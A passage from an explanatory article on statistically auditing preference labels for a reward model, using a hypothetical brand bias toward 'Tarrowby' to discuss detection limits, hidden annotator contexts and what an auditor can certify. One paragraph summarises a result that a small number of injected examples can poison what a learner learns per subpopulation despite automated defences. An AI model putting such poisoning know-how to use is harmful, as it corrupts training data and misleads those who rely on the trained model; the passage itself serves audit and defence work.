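Donoho and Jin describe how rare and how weak such effects can be before detection becomes impossible. They write the share of biased tests as n^(−β) and their average z-score as √(2r ln n). With 10,000 strata, a β of 0.5 means 100 biased strata and a β of 0.75 means 10. A larger r means a stronger bias, and at r = 1 the average biased stratum has a z-score of 4.3, roughly the largest that chance would produce. As n grows, detection is possible only if r exceeds the detection boundary:

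$$\rho(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34,\\[2pt] \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\big)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

Below this boundary, even the best test is hardly better than guessing. An auditor can locate most of the biased strata only if the effect is stronger, with r above β. Any lower threshold for flagging strata would flag more unbiased strata than biased ones. Between ρ(β) and β, an auditor can tell that some strata are biased but can't reliably identify most of them.

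Higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary without requiring β or r to be known. Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg do equally well when biased strata are very rare, but they need stronger effects than higher criticism does when β is below 0.75.

The boundary describes what happens as the number of tests grows without limit, so it can greatly overstate what a real audit can detect. For one weak effect with r = 0.05 and β = 0.5, Donoho and Jin calculated that ten billion tests would give an expected score of 2.3, below the approximate critical value of 2.5.

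The p-value for a higher criticism score can also depend on how it is calculated. In a study of gene activity in leukaemia, Donoho and Jin's simulations gave the score a p-value of about 0.00005, but randomly shuffling the data gave about 0.01. As with Cochran's Q, a significant score could reflect legitimate differences between topics rather than bias.

### Contexts that nobody recorded

All these methods divide the data by variables the auditor can see. Suppose a bias depends on a condition that nobody recorded, such as which version of the labelling software an annotator used. If the condition adds 25 points to the brand's win rate and holds for 2% of the pairs in every combination of recorded variables, dilution leaves a win rate of 50.5% in every stratum the auditor could form. More data would establish the half-point shift, but not that it comes from a 25-point bias in 2% of the pairs.

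If the hidden biases cancel, even that trace disappears. Suppose half of the annotators choose Tarrowby 75% of the time, the other half choose it 25% of the time, and prompts are assigned to them at random. If each pair has one label and no annotator identifier, the labels are statistically identical to fair coin tosses, and no test could distinguish them from neutral annotators' labels, however many labels it used.

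A developer can get past this limit by collecting different information. If the developer links two labels from the same annotator on different Tarrowby pairs, both will favour the brand or both will reject it 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for neutral annotators. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies hidden types of annotator and proves that anonymous two-way choices can't support some decisions that depend on why people disagree. It considers repeated labels from the same annotator and the option not to choose as extra sources of evidence.

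A condition that can't be inferred from the prompt also does less damage, because the reward model averages over it, as in the Borda-count result. The greater danger is a context that the auditor didn't record but the reward model can infer from the prompt, such as a dialect or an unusual turn of phrase. Kearns and colleagues allow for this by giving the classifier information that the auditor can't see and may not know exists. Testing the trained model can reveal this bias only if the test prompts include the context.

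Purely automatic defences cannot always prevent deliberate corruption of the data. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a learner that makes its decision about each subpopulation from that subpopulation's examples alone. If n examples come from k non-overlapping subpopulations, an attacker who adds at most n/k examples can probably change what the learner learns, whichever purely automatic defence is used.

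### What an auditor can honestly claim

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, separate flagging groups that have a problem from certifying groups that don't. They hold certification to a stricter standard because wrongly certifying a group usually does more harm than wrongly flagging one. They limit the expected share of flags that are false alarms, and they base certificates on bounds that hold for all the listed groups at once.

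In one example, they examined a method whose predictions should cover the true value 90% of the time. They took 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input range and could say with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. The bound is weaker for the shorter intervals because they contain less data.

The same distinction applies to Tarrowby. Suppose the developer corrects the travel labels and the auditor repeats the test on 200 strata of 250 informative pairs each. No stratum shows a significant result, and the observed win rates range from 41% to 59%. The audit would probably have flagged a 14-point bias in any given stratum. But allowing for chance in all 200 strata at once adds about 11 points on each side, so the auditor can certify only that the true rates lie between about 30% and 70%. With 2,000 pairs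 per stratum and typical chance variation, the range would narrow to about 43% to 57%, but the audit would need 400,000 informative pairs in total.

An honest claim should therefore name the features tested, the contexts covered, the smallest effect the audit could reliably detect and the range it can certify. It should also say how the auditor chose the fair win rate and which contexts the audit left out. For Tarrowby, it might read:

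> This audit covered 50,000 preference pairs in which exactly one answer named Tarrowby, divided by topic into 200 strata of 250 pairs. It took 50% as the fair win rate, based on 200 fresh judgements of travel pairs, and assumed that the same rate applies to other topics. No stratum differed significantly from 50% after correction for 200 tests. The audit had an 80% chance of flagging a 14-point bias in a given stratum. With 95% confidence, the true win rate in every stratum was between about 30% and 70%. These figures treat the labels as independent. The audit tested no other feature and did not compare languages, annotators or batches. It could easily have missed a biased context of 50 pairs within a stratum, even if Tarrowby had won all 50. The results describe the labels and do not predict how often a model trained on them will recommend the brand.
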